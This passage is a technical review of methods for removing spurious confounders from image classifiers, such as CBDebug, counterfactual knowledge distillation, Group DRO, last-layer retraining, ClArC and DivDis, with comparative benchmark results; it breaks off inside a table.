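In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested this on two such models. PIP-Net learns its own concepts and shows each one as a set of image patches. The Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Model scores written concepts with CLIP.

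Setting the weights of the marked concepts to zero can fail to correct the classifier. Other concepts may carry the same information, so the confounder still affects the answer, or the model may have relied so heavily on the confounder that it has little else to use. Ordinary retraining does not solve the problem, because the same rule still works on the training images. In one example, the original written-concept model used "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake" to recognise waterbirds. After removal of these concepts and ordinary retraining, it used "water". For landbirds, it replaced "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo".

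Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore also changes the training data. It first uses the model's own scores for the marked concepts as approximate confounder labels for every training image. It then makes a second copy of the data in which the class labels are shuffled, which breaks the link between class and confounder, and trains a small classifier to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. If that classifier gives an image's pair of class and concept scores a probability η of being shuffled, the image gets the weight

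u = η / (1 − η)

In the example with 49 per cent waterbirds on water and 1 per cent waterbirds on land, shuffling makes each combination 25 per cent of the data. The ideal weight is 25/49, or about 0.5, for a waterbird on water and 25/1, or 25, for a waterbird on land. These weights give each combination the same total influence.

Such large weights can make training unstable because a few images dominate it. CBDebug therefore also alters images with low weights by adding a marked concept to them. It might blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water and keep the label "waterbird".

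Six computer science graduate students marked the concepts for both models on two tasks. One was Waterbirds, and the other was telling cats from dogs in MetaShift, where the confounder was whether the photograph was taken indoors or outdoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Correction | PIP-Net: birds | PIP-Net: cats and dogs | Written concepts: birds | Written concepts: cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
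| None | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removal and reweighting | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made the written-concept model much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that PIP-Net did better because it has 100 to 200 concepts, while the other model has 10 to 30. CBDebug improved all four results, though the 51.9 per cent has a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions. On cats and dogs, PIP-Net's accuracy for its worst group was still 25 points below its average, so CBDebug had probably not removed the whole rule there.

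The students agreed closely about image patches, averaging 97.9 per cent agreement on the birds and 82.4 per cent on the cats and dogs, but agreement about written concepts was only 51.4 and 44.8 per cent. The students were told to look for confounding concepts, and their instructions included the example of a classifier that recognises wolves by snow. This was a much easier task than that of Adebayo and colleagues' participants, who had to decide whether a classifier was fit for use, in many cases without warning.

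A related method applies one rule to a whole dataset. In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023), Yan, Yu and colleagues clustered Grad-CAM maps to find confounders such as rulers and dark corners in skin photographs. They defined each concept with about 70 images that contained it and 70 that did not. A person can then give an instruction such as "never focus on rulers", and training penalises the classifier's sensitivity to that concept's score.

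In one test, every melanoma in the training set had dark corners, but this link did not hold in the test images. A rule against dark corners raised accuracy on melanomas from 23.5 to 85.0 per cent. In a similar test, a rule against air pockets raised it only from 55.8 to 60 per cent. The researchers chose the rules and knew which confounder each dataset contained, so the results show what a correct rule can do but not whether a dermatologist would think of that rule.

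### Feedback through a vision-language model

A person can also describe how to recognise each class and leave the masks to a vision-language model. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues tested this with short descriptions in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2026).

Their program first selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since a confounding rule tends to produce confident predictions. For each image, it computes an attribution map, keeps the positive contributions and groups them into clusters by location. It then gives GPT-4o the image, its label, the clusters and the class description, and prompts it to reason about which clusters cover something relevant. A second call to the model turns that reasoning into a yes or no for each cluster, using example verdicts that a person has approved. The program turns the irrelevant clusters into a mask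 and retrains the classifier with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty.

One test involved detecting arthritis in 1,000 knee X-rays. A hospital tag appeared on 50 per cent of the X-rays of healthy knees and 2.5 per cent of those of arthritic knees. Selecting images on which the classifier was confident was a good way to find tagged images. Of the images selected this way, 56 per cent had a tag, compared with 25 per cent of randomly chosen images and 2 per cent of the images on which the classifier was least confident.

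Mask quality depended on the vision-language model. Verdict accuracy here is the share of flagged clusters that contained part of a tag.

| Model that judged the clusters | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

Even GPT-4o-mini's masks helped, although most of the clusters it flagged had no tag. Its correct masks may have been enough, just as partial masks were enough for some methods in Friedrich and colleagues' simulations. The retraining may also have helped for reasons unrelated to the areas masked.

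On skin photographs, where coloured plasters mostly appeared beside benign lesions, the method also raised worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy. GPT-4o flagged nearly everything outside the lesion in these photographs. In the knee images it flagged only the tag, because it could not identify the relevant parts of a knee, so the method would probably miss a confounder inside the joint. The method also cannot outline a confounder that covers the whole image.

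The researchers also showed the results to 18 people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging. The participants agreed with GPT-4o's choice of clusters 88 per cent of the time and with its reasoning 87 per cent of the time. In 86 per cent of cases, they thought the maps matched their expectations better after the correction. The participants reviewed the feedback but did not supply it. Their opinion of the maps is also weaker evidence than the gain in worst-group accuracy.

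### What the person still contributes

In some of these methods, a language model can already do most of what the person did, because deciding, for example, that a beach is not part of a bird takes only general knowledge. Enouen and Galhotra repeated their experiment on written concepts with GPT-3.5-turbo in place of the students. Worst-group accuracy on the birds was 58.3 per cent with the model's answers and 51.9 per cent with the students'. On the cats and dogs, it was 87.5 per cent with the model's answers and 89.3 per cent with the students'. Given the large variation between runs, the two sources of feedback worked about equally well.

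Finding the confounder is harder to automate. Lee, Lam and colleagues compared their own ImageNet phrases with keywords from a program that looks for words common in the captions of misclassified images. Classifiers were 45.2 per cent accurate on the groups picked out by the program's top keywords and 21.1 per cent accurate on the groups from the human phrases, so the program had found milder failures. Retraining with its keywords slightly reduced accuracy on those groups. But the program dates from 2023, and current models might do much better.

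The person also defines the task, which determines whether a feature counts as a confounder. In the chest tube example that Zech and colleagues describe, someone has to decide whether the classifier should find every collapsed lung or only untreated ones.

A class description is a natural place to state such decisions, but Koebler and colleagues note that experts may struggle to put their knowledge into words because they learned to recognise some patterns by experience. The main comparisons vary the vision-language model, the selection of images and how the images are divided, but not the description, so they do not measure how much the human part of the method adds.

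### Trust and the order of explanations

Giving feedback can also change how people see the classifier. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) used a simulated system that located objects in images. People who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved in response. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Ragan, 2026), a follow-up with three experiments, found the same effect where there was an objectively correct answer. It is less clear whether the effect applies to judging a concept's relevance, which may be more subjective, as the students' disagreement about written concepts suggests.

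Lower trust may be appropriate when the classifier really has a confounding rule. A more serious worry is that early impressions could distort people's later corrections. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a system's weaknesses early relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but underestimated the system. People who saw its strengths first tended to rely on it too much.

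In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (2026), Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues doubt that order effects apply to explanation feedback. In Nourani and colleagues' study, participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct the system. Honeycutt and colleagues let participants make corrections and found no effect of order, but they compared only separate sessions, and they asked participants about their trust without measuring how far participants followed the system.

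The new study had two experiments, with 359 and 354 people. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. There was no real classifier, so the researchers could control when errors appeared.

In the first experiment, everyone saw the same 40 images, and 60 per cent of the boxes were correct overall. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second. For another it fell from 80 to 40 per cent, and for a third it stayed at 60 per cent. The participants' boxes covered an average of 75 or 76 per cent of the face area in all three groups.

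The order in which people saw errors made a small difference on difficult images where the classifier's box was wrong. People who had seen more errors early placed boxes that overlapped the classifier's by 19 per cent on average, compared with 24 per cent in the other two groups. Perfect corrections would have overlapped by about 12.5 per cent, since half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face and the rest missed it entirely. Early errors therefore made people slightly less likely to follow the classifier when they were unsure, which helped here because the classifier was wrong.

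In the first session of the second experiment, three groups saw a classifier that was 40, 60 or 80 per cent accurate. After a supposed update, all three saw an identical second session. Each group's boxes then covered 78 per cent of the face area, and the classifier's earlier accuracy had no significant effect on how much people agreed with it. Ratings of trust and accuracy did not differ between the groups in either experiment.

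The difficulty of the image mattered far more than the order. In the first experiment, participants' boxes covered 88 per cent of the face area on easy images and 62 per cent on difficult ones. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a significant obstacle to explanation feedback, which seems right for tasks like this one. Their result does not contradict Honeycutt and colleagues' finding about trust, because the new study had no comparison group that gave no feedback.

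The participants also knew they were looking for a face. Someone correcting a real classifier may have to decide whether a highlighted region is a confounder. A long run of sensible explanations could make that person less suspicious of the next one. An experiment to test this would need to hide an unfamiliar confounder among good explanations, vary when it first appears, and retrain a real classifier on the corrections.

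## Which corrections work best when tested side by side?

Which correction works best depends mainly on how many conflicting images are available and whether they are labelled by group. With dozens or more labelled conflicting images, several methods that give those images extra influence work well, with little difference between them. With only eight training images in each minority group, counterfactual knowledge distillation, in which a teacher judges altered images, gives the best results. Much of this evidence comes from Delzer and Bender's comparison of five corrections, and Bender helped devise counterfactual knowledge distillation.

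### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, turned counterfactual images into training data. In its current form, the method has four steps:

1. A program alters a training image as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer, for example from "waterbird" to "landbird".
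2. A teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the class really changed.
3. If the picture now shows a landbird, the flip is true and the program discards it. If it still shows a waterbird, the flip is false, and the program adds the picture to the training set with its old label, "waterbird".
4. The program retrains the classifier on the enlarged set. It can then repeat the process.

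The 2023 version also kept the true flips, with their new label. Delzer and Bender discard them because they expect most true flips to land in groups that are already large.

A false flip usually creates a conflicting image. If the classifier relies on the background, the smallest change that alters its answer is to replace the water with land, which puts a waterbird on land. The 2023 version keeps changing the image until the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.8, because training on images right at the decision boundary would hardly change the classifier.

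In the two-weight model, with weights of 1 and 3, an aligned image of class +1 has a score of 10. To give the wrong class a probability of 0.8, the program must reduce the score to about −1.39, so it lowers the confounder input from 3 to about −0.8 and leaves the core input at 1. The altered image keeps its label, +1, and its factor g, which sets the size of each training step, is 0.8, compared with about 0.00005 for the original image. The altered images therefore dominate the retraining, and each one raises the core weight and lowers the confounder weight.

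This can work even when the minority groups are empty. Bender and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy after correction on the images of squares hardly depended on how strongly the confounder and the class were correlated, even when the correlation was perfect. The rival methods cannot run in that case because they need some images that don't follow the correlation.

The generative model still has to produce combinations that are rare or absent in its training data, and accuracy depends heavily on which program is used. The table gives the average group accuracy that Bender and colleagues measured with four counterfactual programs on 1,000 images, 98 per cent of them aligned.

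| Counterfactual program | Squares | Smiling (watermark) | Cancer in tissue (colour cast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1% | 51.4% | 55.3% |
| ACE | 51.1% | 79.4% | 55.3% |
| DiME | 51.1% | 62.1% | 48.4% |
| FastDiME | 88.1% | 60.6% | 50.8% |
| Smooth Counterfactual Explorer | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.7% |

ACE penalises large changes to the pixels, which may be why it worked on the small watermark but not on the two confounders that fill the image. Only the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which Bender also helped to develop, worked on all three tasks.

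### Human, simulated and random teachers

In most of these experiments, the teacher is an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the spurious correlation. A person can do the same job using a web page that shows the original image, the altered image and two buttons.

Bender and colleagues compared four teachers on the squares, using a weaker correlation of 0.6 (about 80 per cent of images aligned). The oracle improved the classifier most, but a human and a program also improved it. The program had an outline of the core feature and checked whether most of the alteration fell inside it. The fourth teacher accepted or rejected flips at random, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

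The random teacher's result shows that the teacher's answers mattered, but how much random answers hurt probably depends on the dataset. If a classifier relied almost entirely on the background, almost all of its flips would be false, and even a random teacher would mostly add correctly labelled images.

Another control used the same generative model to vary the images, but without trying to change the classifier's answer or consulting a teacher. On the strongly confounded squares dataset, this raised average group accuracy from 51.1 to only 54.9 per cent, compared with 94.5 per cent for counterfactual feedback. It had no effect on three of the other four datasets.

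Counterfactual feedback also improved classifiers whose training data had no spurious correlation. Bender and colleagues infer that the teacher was correcting other, unknown confounders. A simpler possibility is that a classifier trained on 1,000 images benefits from any extra images that a better network has checked.

The teacher's answers can also help to decide when to stop. The 2023 study proposed a measure called feedback accuracy:

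feedback accuracy = flips the teacher accepts as true / all flips made from validation images

The researchers trained a classifier to recognize blond hair in portraits. They brightened every image of one class and darkened every image of the other, so brightness predicted the label perfectly in both the training and validation images. During the correction, feedback accuracy moved in the same direction as accuracy on balanced test images, while validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction. The accuracy curves were similar whether the feedback came from an oracle, a human judging single pairs, or a human using SpRAy-style clusters to judge many alterations at once.

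Validation accuracy was misleading here because hair predicts the label less reliably than brightness did. Some people in the portraits are bald or wear hats, and even the oracle was right on only 91 per cent of the test images. When a classifier switches from brightness to hair, its validation accuracy therefore falls even as it gets better at the task. Feedback accuracy avoids this problem, but it measures agreement with the teacher, so a classifier would score highly if the teacher made the same mistake.

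The same study also tested human correction on a small scale, using a follicle classifier that relied on size. The researchers acted as the teacher for three rounds of 100 counterfactuals. Afterwards, the program turned growing follicles into primordial ones by removing cell layers instead of changing their size. This suggests a better rule, but the only evidence is example pictures, because the team had no unconfounded test set.

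### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, changes what training minimises. A group with few images has little influence on the average loss, so Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: the largest value, over all groups g, of [average loss in group g + C / √n_g]

Here n_g is the number of training images in group g, and C is a constant. The second term makes training lower the loss further in small groups, where a network's accuracy tends to drop more from training to test images. With C = 2 on Waterbirds, the term is about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for each group, raise it when that group's loss is high, and multiply each training step by the weight of the image's group.

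Group DRO stops helping when a network memorises its training images. Once the network fits every one, the loss is near zero in every group and there is no worst group left to improve. With the usual settings, Group DRO and standard training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 per cent on the CelebA hair-colour task. When a much stronger penalty on large parameters prevented memorisation, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7 per cent with Group DRO and fell to 37.8 per cent with standard training.

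Simply giving the small groups more influence provides much of the benefit. When Sagawa and colleagues drew training images equally often from every group and tuned the other settings, worst-group accuracy was 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.3 per cent on hair colour. Standard training reached 63.7 and 47.8 per cent, and Group DRO reached 91.4 and 88.9 per cent.

### Retraining only the last layer

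Deep feature reweighting (DFR) assumes that a confounded network can already recognise the core feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found evidence for this on Waterbirds. They fine-tuned a pretrained network on a version of the dataset with no conflicting images, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent. When they showed it the same birds on a plain grey background, that figure rose to 94 per cent.

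DFR therefore keeps every layer except the last. It fits a new last layer to a small set of images in which all groups are equally large:

minimise over W and b: average of ℓ(W z + b, y) over the balanced images + λ × (sum of the absolute values in W)

Here z is the list of numbers that the second-to-last layer outputs for an image, and W and b are the weights and constants of the new layer. The λ term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. In the two-weight model, a balanced set brings the confounder weight to zero because aligned and conflicting images then push it by equal amounts in opposite directions.

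Refitting the last layer on balanced images works better when the network has not already trained on those images. Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced images from the validation set, fitted the last layer ten times on different balanced samples, and averaged the results. Their comparison of worst-group accuracy includes two other simple methods. One is standard training on a balanced subset of the training images. The other, Just Train Twice, trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong.

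| Method | Images that need group labels | Waterbirds | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Standard training on a balanced subset | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |

These figures do not show whether DFR or Group DRO works better. The Group DRO results match those in Sagawa and colleagues' paper, where standard training on Waterbirds scored 11 points lower than in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments. But DFR takes much less compute and needs fewer group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues add that almost every method in this field uses group labels to choose settings, and that anyone who has such labels should also train on them.

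### The ClArC methods

Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC, is a family of methods that look for the confounder inside the network. They take images of one class, some with the confounder and some without, and record the outputs of a chosen layer, called its activations. A simple version then computes a direction v:

v = average activation with the confounder − average activation without it

The program scales v to a length of 1. Using a single class helps to keep the core feature out of the direction.

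Projective ClArC (P-ClArC), which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced, removes differences along this direction. It replaces every activation a with

a′ = a − v × [v · (a − z)]

where z is the average activation of the images without the confounder. Suppose the activations are the core and confounder inputs of the two-weight model, the direction is (0, 1), and z has a confounder value of −3. An image with activations (1, 3) becomes (1, −3), and so does one that already had (1, −3). The later layers can no longer tell them apart. Further training then adjusts those later layers, while the earlier ones stay fixed so that they cannot bring the confounder back in another direction.

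The method depends on an accurate estimate of the confounder's direction. If the estimate were (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), the projection would leave 60 per cent of the difference that the confounder makes and remove 20 per cent of the difference that the core feature makes.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), from *From Hope to Safety* (2023), leaves the activations alone and penalises the network for responding to the direction:

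loss = prediction loss + λ × (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

Here f(a) is the list of class scores that the later layers compute from a, and ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the activations. The list m gives each class a weight, which can be zero for a class where the feature is legitimate evidence. The penalty resembles Ross and colleagues' penalty on marked pixels, but it acts on a direction inside the network, so it can also handle a colour cast that covers the whole image. In experiments in *From Hope to Safety*, the pixel penalty made networks focus on the object only when the confounder was confined to one place, while RR-ClArC also did so when the confounder was spread across the image. Accuracy on clean images can fall, because the direction may overlap with useful features.

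### Five corrections on nine datasets

Delzer and Bender applied all five methods to the same confounded networks. Every dataset except the follicles had 1,000 images, including one or two minority groups of ten images each. Group DRO, DFR and the two ClArC methods received the true group labels. Counterfactual feedback received no group labels but had an oracle as its teacher. The table gives average group accuracy on test images.

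| Task (minority groups) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (two) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Squares (one) | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling (two) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Smiling (one) | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
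| Blond hair (two) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Blond hair (one) | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Cancer in tissue (two) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue (one) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicles (two) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 78.9% | 84.1% |

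Counterfactual feedback performed best on six of the nine datasets and raised the mean by 19 points, compared with 14 for RR-ClArC and 4 for DFR. Its advantage was clearest on hair colour, where no other method gained more than 2.4 points.

The ranking is less clear for worst-group accuracy, which is closer to the question of whether the confounding rule still causes errors.

| Task (minority groups) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual feedback |
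|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (two) | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Cancer in tissue (two) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Cancer in tissue (one) | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Mean of all nine | 22.3% | 35.8% | 48.4% | 47.9% | 60.5% | 63.4% |

By this measure, counterfactual feedback was best on four datasets and RR-ClArC on three, and their means differ by only 3 points. On the tissue images with two minority groups, counterfactual feedback had the second-highest average group accuracy but misclassified more than half of the group it handled worst.

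It failed on the tissue images with one minority group. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4 per cent, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. DFR had the highest average group accuracy on these images and Group DRO had by far the highest worst-group accuracy, although both were weak on most of the other datasets.

Small differences between the methods may be due to chance. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with group labels from SpRAy, which were almost identical to the true labels on the squares. But RR-ClArC's average group accuracy rose from 79.6 to 86.8 per cent on the version with two minority groups, and P-ClArC's fell from 85.2 to 76.2 per cent on the version with one. Gaps of less than about ten points on a single dataset are therefore weak evidence that one method is better. Counterfactual feedback's 15-point lead on the squares with two minority groups shrinks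 to 8 points when compared with the better RR-ClArC result.

### Was the comparison fair?

The test conditions suited DFR poorly. On every dataset except the follicles, it had only 32 images to learn from, eight per group. These came from the training set because Delzer and Bender did not want to give one method extra data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. On the follicles, DFR had 372 images, and the network initially classified only 81.6 per cent of them correctly. DFR gained 10 points there and came second.

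DFR failed on the squares mainly because it lacked suitable images. Counterfactual feedback also retrained only the last layer of the same network, and it reached 94.5 per cent, so the second-to-last layer must have kept enough information about the square. Delzer and Bender suggest another reason, that a simple feature such as brightness may be easier to separate in earlier layers, and some evidence supports this idea in general. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard key features before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by using features from all layers.

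Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage. People normally use it to train a network from the start, but here it was applied to one that had already memorised most of the conflicting images. The smallest groups had so few images that it might have performed poorly even if used from the start.

The teacher in counterfactual feedback was trained on balanced data, so it had learned from many conflicting images and passed on some of that knowledge through its verdicts. The other four methods were told which of their images were conflicting but had only a handful of them. Bender and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 study that anyone who has balanced data should just train on it. The trained teacher is useful in research as a stand-in for an expert, and the results apply to real projects only if an expert would judge the altered images about as well. The human teacher's results on the squares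 and the 2023 curves suggest that this is possible on easy images.

In counterfactual feedback, the oracle also helped to choose the final network. Delzer and Bender chose the stopping point by feedback accuracy, which used thousands of the oracle's verdicts. For the other methods, they chose settings by average group accuracy on validation images, with only two images in each minority group. This difference mattered most for RR-ClArC, which has many settings and is very sensitive to them. On the smiling task with SpRAy labels, it scored 57.0 per cent, although another of its 20 best-looking versions would have scored about as well as the one chosen with true labels. Part of the gap between the methods may therefore reflect better selection rather than better correction.

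The comparison may also not be fully independent, since Bender is the lead author of both earlier papers on the method and Delzer co-authored the 2025 one. On the five datasets that appear in both studies, the scores for counterfactual feedback are identical to the decimal, so the later study does not seem to have rerun those tests. DFR's scores do differ. On the tissue images with two minority groups, for example, it reached 71.9 per cent in 2025 and 63.2 per cent in 2026.

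Some of Delzer and Bender's choices put the winning method at a disadvantage. They searched extensively for good ClArC settings but ran the winning method for a single round with mostly standard settings, because a wide search would have taken too much computing time. However, those standard settings came from the method's developers, who had already worked with the same kinds of images.

The size of the advantage also depends on the starting network. Delzer and Bender trained their network from random parameters. In the 2025 study, Bender and colleagues also used UNI, a large pretrained network for tissue images, and trained only a new last layer. Average group accuracy was 70.6 per cent without correction, 73.6 per cent with DFR and 75.2 per cent with counterfactual feedback, a lead of only 1.6 points over DFR.

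### What group labels cost and who supplies them

In these benchmarks, group labels took the researchers almost no effort to get. Sagawa and colleagues pasted in the Waterbirds backgrounds themselves, CelebA comes with a gender label for every portrait, and the tissue collection records which hospital each image came from. In a new project, someone has to discover the confounder and then label images by it.

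Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, or 4,795 labels for Waterbirds and 162,770 for CelebA. DFR needs only a small set balanced across groups, but collecting it can still take a lot of work. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the images, a person has to look through about 800 random images to find eight from that group.

SpRAy can replace some of this labour when it finds usable clusters, but errors in its labels can cancel the benefit of a correction. When Delzer and Bender corrected the follicle network, RR-ClArC reached 79.8 per cent with the true labels but only 68.8 per cent with SpRAy's, below the uncorrected network's 72.5 per cent. Switching from the true labels to SpRAy's also lowered DFR from 82.7 to 76.1 per cent, but raised P-ClArC from 76.6 to 78.3 per cent.

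Counterfactual feedback requires many judgments, though no group labels. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, so a person in the oracle's place would have had to judge 4,000 pairs. At five seconds each, that would take about five and a half hours. The number could probably be smaller, since the 2023 study used 500 images per round on portraits and 100 on follicles. The method also requires the most computation of the five, because it involves training a generative model and then creating every altered image. P-ClArC, by comparison, usually finished its final training in a minute or two.

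People who label groups must know what the confounder is but may need no expertise in the task. If the confounder is the hospital, existing records may already contain the labels. Judging counterfactuals does not require knowing the confounder, but the person must be able to recognise the class, even in an artificial picture. After the failure on the tissue images, Delzer and Bender looked through the altered pictures and found changed cells in some and changed colours in others. They could not tell what had gone wrong, because judging whether an altered picture shows cancer takes a pathologist's training.

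## Can a person choose between rules that fit the training data equally well?

A person can choose between two such rules by labelling a single image, if a program has found both rules and an image on which they disagree. Several methods therefore train two or more classifiers to fit the same labelled images but give different answers on unlabelled ones. Making sure that the right rule is among the candidates is usually harder than choosing between them.

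### When every training image agrees

Suppose a bird collection has no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. The background rule and the bird rule then both classify every training image correctly, and every held-out image from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out images. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations.

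In the two-weight model, the comparison is exact. The margin on every training image is w_c + 3w_s, so requiring a margin of 10 gives one equation with two unknowns:

| Core weight | Confounder weight | Margin, training image | Margin, conflicting image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | −8 |
| −2 | 4 | 10 | −14 |

Gradient descent from zero reaches the second row, but nothing in the data favours it over the first.

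D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified problems, where a classifier can use the right rule without losing accuracy on familiar images, from cases where the confounder improves that accuracy. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around moles they suspect, using knowledge that the photograph does not contain, so the most accurate classifier for those photographs has to use the ink. The researchers also found that changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters, for example, could change how a classifier behaved on unfamiliar images without changing its held-out accuracy.

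Training a few networks from different seeds and keeping the best works poorly when the confounder is much easier to learn, because every network then learns it. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tried this on a version of Waterbirds without conflicting training images. Choosing the better of two independently trained networks gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.0 per cent, while their own method, DivDis, reached 82.4 per cent.

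### Training classifiers to disagree

DivDis uses one network with several "heads", which are separate final layers that each give their own answer. It also needs unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used, some of them conflicting. Training minimises

Σᵢ (prediction loss of head i) + λ₁ × Σ (mutual information between each pair of heads) + λ₂ × Σᵢ (class imbalance of head i)

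The first term uses the labelled images, so every head has to fit them. The other two use the unlabelled images. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's:

Σ p(a, b) × log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images for which the first head predicts a and the second predicts b, and the sum covers all pairs of predictions. Suppose the four groups of birds are equally common in the unlabelled images. If both heads classify by the background, the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. If one classifies by the background and the other by the bird, each pair of predictions occurs for one quarter of the images and the mutual information is zero.

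Rewarding disagreement alone would not work as well, because one head could reverse all of the other's answers on the unlabelled images while relying on the same feature. The mutual information between the heads would still be 0.69, so DivDis penalises this too. The last term compares a head's share of answers in each class with an expected share, which stops the head from putting nearly all the unlabelled images in one class.

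A parallel method, D-BAT, does reward disagreement. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one model in the usual way and then train a second with the loss

prediction loss + α × average of −log[p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0)]

where p₁(0) is the first model's probability for class 0, and so on. The average is over unlabelled images, and the bracket is the probability that the two models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

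### What one answer is worth

Suppose two candidate rules are equally likely to be the right one. One correct label for an image on which they disagree is enough to show which is right. Labels for images on which they agree leave the two rules equally likely, however many are collected.

If a labeller is wrong 10 per cent of the time, one answer about an image on which two rules disagree gives 90 per cent confidence in the chosen rule, and a majority of three independent answers gives 97 per cent. More answers help less if the mistakes have a common cause, for example if the labeller also judges tissue by the hospital's colour cast. With more than two candidate rules and two possible labels, each answer can at best halve the list, so eight candidates need at least three answers.

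Trained heads only approximate these rules, so a few more labels are sensible. Lee, Yao and Finn prove that if people label randomly chosen images, the best of N heads wins with probability at least 1 − δ after

m = 2 × (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For two heads, a 5 per cent risk of choosing wrongly and a difference of 50 points, this gives about 35 labels. The guarantee is cautious. With two perfect rules and a balanced set, five random labels have a 97 per cent chance of including a conflicting image.

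Choosing which images to label reduces the number of labels needed. DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads' outputs differ, and a person labels those at the top. In a test on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, labelling one image chosen this way was enough to find the better head, while random selection worked with 32 images.

### How well DivDis works

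Lee, Yao and Finn removed all conflicting images from the training sets of several benchmarks and used 16 labels to choose between two heads. They used stored labels instead of asking a person. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on four tasks with CelebA portraits.

| Task (confounder) | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
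| Open mouth (lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| "Attractive" (smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
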